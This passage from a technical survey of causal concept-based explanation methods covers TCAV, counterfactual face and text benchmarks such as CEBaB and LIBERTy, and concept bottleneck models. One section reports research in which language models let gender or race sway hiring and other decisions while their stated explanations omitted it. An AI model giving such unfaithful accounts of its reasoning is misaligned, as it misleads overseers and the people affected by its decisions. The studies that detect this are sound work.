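
A TCAV score is a fraction of pictures, not an effect size, so a score of 0.76 does not strictly overestimate an effect of 0.00. The more serious problem is that colour scored 1.0 both for the network that ignored it and for one whose output it changed by 0.58, so a user could not have told the two networks apart by this score.

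The results for faces are less certain than the others. Nobody can photograph the same person with naturally different hair, so the "true" effects in the last two rows come from StarGAN, another learned image generator, which could have the same faults as the first. Learned generators can also be badly wrong. In one test with bars, a second version of the method, which redraws real pictures instead of inventing pairs, estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

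Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on an estimate. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and for the digits the effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. Changing an irrelevant dummy concept should have almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

### Adding a causal model of the concepts

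In Goyal and colleagues' equations, concepts can share causes but cannot cause one another, so an intervention on one concept leaves all the others alone. This works for cars and bicycles. It doesn't work for age, because ageing turns hair grey. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, deal with this in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. Their framework has three parts:

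- **The classifier, h**, turns a picture x into a prediction ŷ.
- **The map α** turns concepts into a picture, x = α(z, w). Here z stands for the values of the concepts, and w for everything else in the picture, such as the background.
- **The causal model M** is a structural causal model whose variables are the concepts.

To explain a prediction, one infers z and w from the photograph and sets a concept to a new value. The causal model then gives the counterfactual values of the downstream concepts. Finally, α generates the new face with the same w, and one runs the classifier on it.

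The measure they use is Pearl's probability of sufficiency. Among cases with concept value z and prediction ŷ, it is the probability that setting the concept to z′ would change the prediction to ŷ′:

PS = P(ŷ under do(z = z′) equals ŷ′ | z, ŷ)

The probability of sufficiency differs from the causal concept effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier judges 80 out of 100 people without grey hair to be young. Giving all 100 grey hair changes 20 of those 80 predictions to "old" and 5 of the other 20 to "young". The causal concept effect in this group is the average change, 15 out of 100 or 0.15, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. The probability of sufficiency for "old" is 20 out of 80, or 0.25. It measures how often grey hair would be enough to change the prediction for someone the classifier now considers young, which is closer to what a person asking about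 a decision wants to know.

Bjøru and colleagues applied the framework to two CelebA classifiers, one for "young" and one for "attractive", both more than 80 per cent accurate. The vocabulary for each classifier consisted of the attributes most correlated with its label. An algorithm proposed the causal structure, using a large language model to set the direction of the arrows, and the researchers corrected it by hand. For instance, they made age and gender independent because they judged the correlation in CelebA to be spurious. They used StarGAN to generate the changed faces.

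The data don't fully determine a causal model of this kind. Age and gender could determine whether a person has grey hair by any of 16 rules, and the researchers chose how common each rule is, as long as the model fitted the data. In their model, 77 per cent of people never go grey. Their figures imply that a young man without grey hair would have about a 22 per cent chance of having it if he were old, and a young woman about a 7 per cent chance. These numbers are for photographs of celebrities, many of whom presumably dye their hair.

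### What the age classifier responded to

The table gives the probability that changing one concept would turn the prediction "young" into "old".

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |
| Make the person old | 0.972 |

The last row is nearly a tautology, because "young" is the label the classifier learned to predict, so it is more useful as a check that the generator can draw old age. The result for grey hair is more informative, especially when split by gender. Adding grey hair was enough for 58 per cent of the men but only 18 per cent of the women. Among men with glasses the figure was 81 per cent, though that group had only 43 pictures. A developer would have good reason to check whether the classifier depends too much on men's hair.

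For the attractiveness classifier, Bjøru and colleagues compared their results with TCAV. Among young people classified as unattractive, adding arched eyebrows changed the classification for 3.4 per cent of women and 0.3 per cent of men. In a similar group that wasn't limited to young people, arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores of all, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Some difference is natural, since TCAV counts any rise in the classifier's score, while the probability of sufficiency counts only changed classifications. But *removing* arched eyebrows changed the classification to attractive for 21 per cent of men, although the TCAV results suggested that this would almost never raise the classifier's score. The researchers suspect that correlated traits influenced the TCAV results. StarGAN may also have altered more than the eyebrows, or a full change may affect the classifier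 differently from the tiny step used in TCAV.

### One total effect in three vocabularies

Suppose that a classifier computes a score for "old" from three visible traits (all numbers here are invented):

score = 0.5 × grey hair + 0.1 × glasses + 0.3 × wrinkles

Each trait is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Making a young person old raises the probability of grey hair by 0.4 and of glasses by 0.5, and always adds wrinkles. On average, the score rises by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55. This is the total effect of age. As with debt in the loan network, how much of it is direct depends on which mediators the model includes:

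| Vocabulary | Total effect of age | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Young, grey hair, glasses | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Young and every visible trait | 0.55 | 0.00 |

With "young" as the only concept, the entire effect of age is direct, and the generator has to add the grey hair, glasses and wrinkles. In the second vocabulary, the causal model determines hair and glasses, leaving the generator to add only the wrinkles. In the third, age affects the picture only through named traits, so its direct effect is zero.

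Bjøru and colleagues use these three vocabularies, without giving numbers, to argue that explanations should report total effects. Someone who treats "young" as independent of the other concepts changes it without changing hair or glasses, and so measures only its direct effect. With the third vocabulary, that person would conclude that age makes no difference to the classifier, even though the classifier responds only to signs of age.

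This happened with a photograph of a woman whom the classifier correctly judged to be young. When StarGAN made her old without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still judged her young. Adding either one changed the prediction. Treating the concepts as independent therefore gave age a probability of sufficiency of 0. The causal model gave 0.121, which is the probability that she would have grey hair or glasses if she were old. So that number depends on the assumed population of celebrities as much as on the classifier.

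Over the whole group, the error was small (0.966 instead of 0.972) because the other signs of age that StarGAN draws were usually enough. The error was larger for makeup, which in the researchers' model can make a nose look pointier and eyebrows more arched. Adding makeup changed the attractiveness classification for 41 per cent of young women who wore none, but the estimate fell to 35 per cent when the nose and eyebrows were held fixed.

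The argument for total effects is convincing if the question is what would have happened had the person been older. But an auditor checking whether the classifier uses anything besides hair and glasses needs the direct effect, which is well defined once the vocabulary is fixed. The total effect also stays the same only if the causal arrows are right. In CelebA, for example, gender and smiling are linked, which could be due to social expectations or to how the photographs were selected. If selection explains the link, a model in which gender causes smiling will wrongly change people's smiles when it changes their gender.

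Even if the arrows in the causal graph are right, the data may not determine a counterfactual probability exactly. Bjøru and colleagues calculated the range of values possible across all causal models consistent with their data. The range was narrow for the queries they report, such as 0.121 to 0.138 for the woman in the photograph, but they warn that it can run from 0 to 1 for rare cases. Two causal models could then fit the data equally well while one gives a probability of 0 and the other gives 1, leading to opposite explanations of the same prediction.

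### Outputs that no single concept explains

Changing one concept at a time can also miss the cause. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) gives the example of a diagnosis that requires either symptoms A and B or symptoms C and D. If a patient has all four, removing any one doesn't change the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis depends entirely on these symptoms.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of minimal concept sets. A *sufficient* set preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A *contrastive* set changes the prediction when the set is erased. Either kind is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. For the patient with all four symptoms, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. The minimal contrastive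 sets are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}, because preventing the diagnosis requires removing at least one symptom from each sufficient pair.

They tested this on classifiers of animals, vehicles and satellite images. The concepts were words, which they turned into directions with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. To erase a word, they removed its direction from the picture's vector. Many pictures had hundreds of minimal sets. The main results were for four groups of pictures, such as the trucks that one model had misclassified. For each group, five or fewer sets covered every picture under at least one method of erasure. Short sets applied to more pictures than long ones. Erasing "taxi" alone changed the prediction for 70 per cent of the misclassified trucks.

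Other sets made little sense. The leading explanations for correctly classified cropland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". These may reflect real quirks of the classifiers, or the directions in CLIP's space may just not represent the concepts their words name.

Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same under every combination of the remaining concepts, and 300 words give far too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the other concepts at once and assume that restoring some of them would not change the prediction. In their tests, this assumption held in 53 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the group of pictures. It fails for another of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's examples, the "exclusive or", where the output is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts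 is present. If both are present, the output is "no", and it is still "no" after both are erased, so neither concept appears to matter, even though erasing just one would have changed the output. Canizales and colleagues prove that the contrastive sets do not depend on this assumption.

### When the true cause is missing from the vocabulary

A face classifier might judge age by the graininess of the photograph, because the older people in its training data were photographed with older cameras. Suppose grain is not among the concepts. If it is unrelated to all of them, every concept will have a weak effect, and the user can at least tell that something is missing. The result is worse if grain often occurs with grey hair. A generator trained on the same photographs may then add grain whenever it draws grey hair, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the effect of the grain to the hair.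 Bjøru and colleagues describe this danger in general terms, and their framework rules it out only by assuming that w is independent of the concepts.

They chose concepts that correlate with the label "young", which finds traits that *ought* to indicate age but may miss others that the classifier uses. They warn against letting such expectations limit the choice of concepts, and suggest that automatic methods could propose more.

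One can also measure what the vocabulary misses. *Why Fake?* (2026) splits a deepfake detector's score into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. Canizales and colleagues erase the whole vocabulary and count how many predictions change. With 150 words, at least 75 per cent of CLIP's own predictions changed under all three methods of erasure. The rest, up to a quarter, depended on something else or stayed the same for another reason. A changed prediction doesn't prove that the words were the right ones. CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions, and some of the vocabularies contained 300 words, so erasing all of them could remove more than half of the space. A useful comparison would be how many predictions change after erasing 300 random directions.

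### When the generator changes more than the concept

StarGAN learned to redraw faces so that other networks recognise the requested attributes and so that reversing the change restores the original. Neither requirement guarantees that it changes only what the user asked for. Bjøru and colleagues point out that it also treats age as either "young" or "old". When it redraws a woman who is nearly old and keeps her "young", it may make her look younger. If the user asked for a different nose and her younger appearance changes the prediction, the explanation wrongly attributes that change to the nose. They also say that the poor quality of the faces with grey hair may have contributed to the result for one man.

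Some of their numbers look suspicious for this reason. Adding a five o'clock shadow to images of young women changed the classifier's label to attractive for 14 per cent of those it had labelled unattractive. The classifier may really respond to the shadow this way, but StarGAN may also have smoothed the women's skin. Bjøru and colleagues checked the generator by looking at samples. A better control would be to redraw every face with all its concepts unchanged and count how many predictions change.

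Newer generators should improve picture quality. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the concept predictor into the image generator, so a user can switch "smiling" from 0 to 1 directly. But the concepts still come from a dataset's labels, and a more realistic picture can still contain a change the user didn't ask for, which may be harder to notice.

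Canizales and colleagues found that removing the right concepts from a picture may not change the prediction as expected. They took sets of concepts whose erasure inside the model changes the prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships, and used an image generator to remove them from the pictures. The classifiers still gave the original answer for 96 per cent of the edited pictures. The concepts remained in the models' internal vectors, apparently because the models had inferred them from the rest of the scene. "The ship needs the sea" was therefore true only of the vector, but a reader given just the word "sea" can't tell whether the explanation is about the vector or the photograph.

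## Text classifiers explained by changing one fact in a review or a CV

Replacing "she" with "he" in a CV is much easier than redrawing a face, but it is harder to decide what else should change. Had the applicant been a man, he would probably have had a different first name, and perhaps a different degree and career. A classifier may respond differently if the degree is changed as well as the pronouns, so the effect of gender on the classifier has no definite size until someone decides what changes along with gender. Researchers made this choice differently in two benchmarks for explanations of text classifiers, and a method that did best on the first did badly on the second.

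### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To check whether an explanation method correctly estimates a concept's effect, one needs to know the true effect. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) obtained it by having crowdworkers edit restaurant reviews, starting with 2,299 from the booking site OpenTable. The four concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. A worker might be asked, for example, to make the service negative and keep everything else the same. With the edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts, and five workers gave each text a star rating. In a toy example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars, and five once the waiter is friendly.

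Each pair of reviews gives an *individual causal concept effect*:

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the original text, and x′ is the text the same person would have written if one concept had been different. The classifier's output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect of changing the concept is also a list. The causal concept effect is the average of these effects over many texts.

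One of the classifiers was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. When a review's description of the food changed from negative to positive, the classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, and the workers' ratings rose by 1.84. The same change for service raised the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars but the workers' by only 0.98, so service affected the classifier's ratings more than it affected people's.

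The researchers then had explanation methods estimate these effects without seeing the edited reviews. The methods included TCAV and two that remove a concept from the classifier's activations. As a baseline, they picked another real review with the concept values that the edited one should have, and compared the classifier's output for it with the output for the original review. No method clearly beat this baseline, and only two matched it on any measure of error.

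A year later, language models were good enough to write the edits. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had ChatGPT change one concept in a review and hold its confounders fixed. Their rule for such edits is to let mediators vary, unless one wants only the direct effect. CEBaB could not really test this part of the rule, because none of its four concepts causes another. Averaged over five classifiers, the errors were:

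| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A random review with the desired concept value | 0.66 |
| The baseline from CEBaB | 0.58 |
| The best method for finding a similar review | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples of edits | 0.30 |
| A small model trained on people's edits | 0.28 |

Gat and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard called *order-faithfulness*. A method meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect, even if its numbers are on the wrong scale. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard if the approximations give the right prediction on average, which a language model's edits may not do. Methods that use only observed data can fail it, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without altering the explanation.

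### CVs generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model. They wrote down the causes of each concept, drew the concept values from these equations, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn the values into text. There are three datasets:

- **Workplace violence.** In a simulated interview, a nurse answers questions about age, gender, department and so on, and the classifier predicts whether the nurse experiences no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. The causal graph is a simplified version of one from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
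- **Disease reports.** A patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and the classifier chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Here the label causes the concepts, because the disease produces the symptoms.
- **CVs.** An applicant writes a personal statement, and the classifier rates the applicant's quality. Gender, race and age affect education, which in turn affects work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates.

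GPT-4o's output is normally partly random, so two texts about the same applicant would differ for reasons unrelated to the concepts. The researchers switched this randomness off. GPT-4o would then produce the same bland text whenever it was given the same concept values, so they also gave it a persona and a template. For a CV, the persona supplies a motivation, a professional skill and a family anecdote, and the template supplies a structure taken from a real personal statement.

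The researchers produce a counterfactual in the usual three steps. First, they keep the original persona, template and noise terms, which are all recorded here. Then they set one concept to a new value. Finally, they recompute everything that depends on that concept and have GPT-4o write the new text.

The next table applies LIBERTy's equations to an invented applicant, a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44. Each value is a code number, and the model rounds every result to the nearest allowed code. Her race and age are both coded 1, and gender is coded 0 for a woman and 1 for a man.

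| Concept | Equation | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.35 | 1.15: bachelor's | 1.55: master's |
| Experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.5 | 1.3: 6–10 years | 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.25 | 0.95: medium | 1.4: medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.35 | 0.15: no | 0.35: no |
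| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.3: no | 0.6: yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.7: potential hire | 1.6: recommended |

The man's CV therefore mentions a higher degree, a longer career and a certificate, and LIBERTy counts the entire resulting change in the classifier's output as the effect of gender. A classifier could show a large effect by this measure even if swapping only the words "woman" and "man" would not change its output.

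### Scoring the methods

Imagine that a classifier gives the woman's CV probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended", and gives the man's 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The individual effect is (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3). If an explanation method estimates (0, −0.2, +0.2), its *error distance* is the mean of three numbers:

- the straight-line distance between the two lists, 0.14
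- the difference between their lengths as vectors, 0.09
- the cosine distance, which compares only their directions, 0.06

The mean is about 0.10, and a perfect estimate would score 0.

LIBERTy's order-faithfulness score measures how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes to the same text. Suppose losing her degree would have an effect of (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2) on the woman's result, and the method estimates (+0.3, −0.3, 0). For "potential hire", the true effect of changing gender is −0.2, which is lower than the −0.1 for losing the degree. The method reverses this order because it estimates −0.2 for gender and −0.3 for the degree. It gets the order right for the other two labels, so it scores 0.67. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

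Toker and colleagues tested the methods on five classifiers. Three were small models trained on LIBERTy's texts, and the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, received only instructions. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity judged by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
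| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (disease reports only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching means finding existing texts that have the desired concept value and otherwise resemble the original. Linear erasure removes from the activations all information that a linear classifier could use to predict a concept. The researchers applied it only to the disease reports, where a symptom can be absent, and only to the three trained models. The generated counterfactuals scored 0.59 and 0.47 on the same models and reports, only slightly better than erasure.

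The winning method had an advantage that it would often lack in practice. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and one of the five classifiers was the same kind of network trained for the same task. The method's error was only 0.16 for that classifier. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, not much better than the 0.53 from general text similarity, so the method would add little for someone explaining a large commercial model.

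The methods also missed an effect that an auditor would want to know about. Work experience, education and race had the largest average effects on GPT-4o's ratings of CVs, but the winning method listed age instead of race in the top three, and the generated counterfactuals replaced race with socioeconomic status.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewarded methods for imitating human edits. Its correct answers came from people who changed a few words in a short review, and language models edit in much the same way. The 2023 results support this, since the best method was a model trained on the human edits. In LIBERTy, the correct answer follows from equations that Gemini was not given. Gemini may predict that a man would have had a different career, but it has no basis for predicting that he would have had a master's degree in this invented world.

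This can't be the whole explanation. In the disease reports, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so for the other five symptoms it is correct to change only the symptom itself. Yet the generated counterfactuals did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Matching on predicted concept values also tries to keep all the other concepts the same, and it still beat the generated counterfactuals on every dataset. Telling Gemini which concepts were confounders or mediators made little difference in a test on the CVs, where four different prompts gave errors between 0.54 and 0.59.

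Part of the gap may come from the wording. Gemini edits an existing text, while GPT-4o writes LIBERTy's counterfactuals from scratch. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. But the new CV also includes a claim that she has taken opportunities to lead teams, which isn't in the original. By LIBERTy's definition, this addition is part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o is one of the causal model's equations. Few people would take "her socioeconomic status raised her score" to include such an addition.

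In CEBaB, "changing a concept" therefore means changing what a text says about one concept and leaving the rest alone, while in LIBERTy it also includes the consequences for other concepts and for GPT-4o's choice of words. A method can estimate one of these effects well and the other badly, so neither benchmark's ranking shows which method is more faithful in general.

### Does it matter that the texts are synthetic?

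Real applicants didn't write LIBERTy's CVs, and its equations are only loosely based on statistics about real people. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to be faithful to the classifier, not to society. A classifier responds in a definite way to any two texts, whatever their origin, and the people building a benchmark need to know exactly how the two texts are related. The researchers also had 13 people check the texts. On a scale of 1 to 5, these annotators rated the counterfactuals 4.44 on average for how plausibly the same person might have written them in a parallel world. The CVs scored lowest, at 4.07, and the annotators could find or infer only about 85 per cent of the concept values in them.

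The reply is right that the benchmark can measure a classifier's responses without a realistic causal graph, but the graph decides which two texts to compare. An employer who wants to know how much better real women would have done as men needs to know the real causes of education, which LIBERTy's equations don't supply. The setting also favours matching, because the candidate texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the texts to be explained. Real CVs are more varied, so close matches may be rare. Toker and colleagues point out that language models write a growing share of real text, but those models don't all use one fixed set of templates. Testing on human-written text as well would help. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) does this by combining LIBERTy's disease reports with film reviews and data from Reddit.

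### GPT-4o's response to gender, age and race

LIBERTy also measures how sensitive a classifier is to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities. A sensitivity of 0.2 means that a tenth of the total probability has moved between labels. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o has low sensitivity to demographic concepts, which they suspect is due to OpenAI's later training to reduce bias.

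| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Effect on the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (CVs) | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Age (CVs) | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Race (CVs) | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Certificates (CVs) | 0.227 | 0.599 |
| Volunteering (CVs) | 0.251 | 0.586 |
| Race (workplace violence) | 0.724 | 0.484 |

The full figures support this only in part. GPT-4o was about as insensitive to certificates and volunteering as to gender, though no one trains a model to ignore certificates. It had not been given LIBERTy's labels, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce the invented effects. In the nurse interviews, it was more sensitive to race than the other four classifiers.

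These are also total effects. Changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree, so GPT-4o's sensitivity of 0.208 could come from the degree, the word "woman", or both. Testing whether training has made the model ignore gender itself requires changing the gender while keeping the qualifications the same.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Language models can explain their own answers, and researchers can test those explanations by editing the text the model is given. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

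To measure this more generally, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then compared each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it. The correlation between the two (1 would be perfect) was 0.56 to 0.75 for three models on questions designed to reveal social bias, and 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions. These figures are rough because there were only 30 questions of each kind. The models are also old now. In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet most, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

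Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads a few CVs or loan applications and proposes concepts that might matter. The method then generates two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. It reports a concept if it reliably shifts decisions and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flips. In hiring, it reported that five of seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

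These edits leave the qualifications unchanged, so they are meant to measure the direct effect of gender. That is the right effect to measure for a charge of discrimination, which usually concerns how an equally qualified man would have fared. LIBERTy's total effect is more relevant to whether a hiring system passes on earlier inequalities, for example in education.

Even the direct effect depends on how the edits signal gender. The researchers signalled it by changing pronouns, first names or explicit words such as "male". In four versions of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points without citing gender. In two other versions, the model cited gender too often to be classed as leaving it out. An automatic check rejected 42 per cent of the proposed concepts because their edits made unintended changes, and the researchers acknowledge that some faulty edits may have passed.

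Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to single-concept edits for two reasons. Changing one concept at a time can't reveal how concepts interact, and it can produce incoherent cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, for example, it described medically inconsistent patients. They used real records instead, pairing each case with another that differed in at most two features. A second language model then predicted the first model's answer to the new case, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

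gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11 and 37 per cent for 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five models making the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

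These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. A bias of 3 points changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits it can still predict almost all of a model's answers. An average gain in prediction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation mentions a small bias, even one that would affect many people in a large hiring system.

A model can also edit a text itself to try to flip its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models succeeded more often, and the evidence they changed overlapped more with what people had marked as important.

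Looking inside the model has not yet helped on such tests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to find what causes it. They then gave an AI agent the results of common interpretability techniques and asked it to predict how a model would respond to edited prompts. None of the techniques improved its predictions.

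## Bird and flight models built to decide through named concepts

The methods described so far all start from a finished model, which may contain nothing that matches "grey hair" or "years of experience". One can instead choose the concepts first and build a model that can reach its output only through them. Each concept then has its own place in the model, so nobody has to search for it. But a unit labelled "wing colour" may also carry other information.

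### Two stages and a correction by hand

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea that researchers had used for faces and animals a decade earlier. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, g, turns a picture x into a value for each concept. The second, f, receives only those values and computes the prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The researchers built such models for two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The models needed concept labels for every training picture but not for new ones.

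The two stages can learn independently, with f trained on the true concept labels. They can learn in sequence, with f trained on g's predictions. Or they can learn jointly, by minimising one combined loss:

loss = error on the task + λ × error on the concepts

A small λ lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for accurate predictions.

Using the bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the x-rays, the joint model's root mean square error was 0.42, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. It identified 80 per cent of the birds correctly, against 82.5 per cent for the ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing, the joint model identified 52 per cent correctly, against 37 per cent for the ordinary network.

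The model appealed mainly because people could correct it while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value, and the second stage recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

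Both tasks suited the method. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to assign the grade. In the bird data, the researchers gave all members of a species the same attributes, so supplying enough correct attributes nearly identifies the species. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason and because real experts make mistakes.

They also note that such a correction intervenes on the model's *predicted* concept, not on the knee. If swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, a model can still use swelling to predict the grade. Changing the predicted swelling will then change the predicted grade, even though draining the knee would not cure the arthritis.

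One x-ray model got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. It was a joint model trained with a λ of 0.01, which put very little weight on the concepts. Its second stage had evidently learned to use something other than the correct concept values.

### What leaks through a concept

A concept's value in these models is usually a number, such as a probability of 0.93, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which is called leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Knowing whether an animal has fur and a tail isn't enough to distinguish cats from dogs, because both animals have both. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage gives cats 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and gives dogs 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for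 tail. The second stage can then tell them apart by checking which number is larger.

Leakage makes both the explanation and the user's corrections unreliable. A user who sees "fur: 0.97, tail: 0.95" will conclude that the model predicted "cat" because of the fur and the tail. If she sets both to 1, she erases the only difference between the model's scores for a cat and a dog. Setting "fur" to 1 changes both the model's estimate of fur and a hidden signal about the species, so its effect on the prediction is as unclear as the effect of raising total cholesterol.

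Two studies in 2021 showed how easily a concept bottleneck model can use information other than its named concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. A model given only the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Most of the information they used therefore can't have been the named concept.

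Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the first stage can pass on extra information about the task even when the stages are trained separately. Margeloiu and colleagues had hoped separate training would prevent this, because the first stage never sees the task. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a first stage on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second stage then used these two values to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were "no" for every picture, so a model using only those labels could do no better than guessing, at 50 per cent. The model got 69 per cent right because the score for "is a 4" depends on how much a picture looks like a 4, which reveals something about which digit it is.

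A model can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible digit pictures at random 100 times and treated each division as a concept. A model using the scores for these concepts distinguished odd from even digits with 92 per cent accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to 78 per cent, still far above chance. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model's concepts are relevant to its task.

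### Repairs, and a defence of leakage

Havasi and colleagues let only yes-or-no concept values through, so the model can't use the difference between 0.97 and 0.95. Such "hard" models had been less accurate, for two reasons that the researchers tried to address. First, the usual models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent, for instance, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. The new version predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. On the bird data, it got all 112 concepts right for 81.4 per cent of pictures and the species right for 81.7 per cent. A joint model with a small λ got the species right for 82.1 per cent of pictures, but all the concepts right for only 0.1 per cent.

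The second reason is that the vocabulary may lack something the task requires. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the model learns for itself, and a score for how much of the relevant information the named concepts hold:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the information that the concepts c give about the label y, and I(y; c, x) is the information that the concepts and the picture x give together. A score of 1 means the picture adds no information beyond the concepts. The unnamed variables remain unexplained, but a user can see how much the model depends on them and switch them off.

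*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer relate to what the pictures show, and retraining the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which gets its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly because its second stage uses information about the class from continuous concept values.

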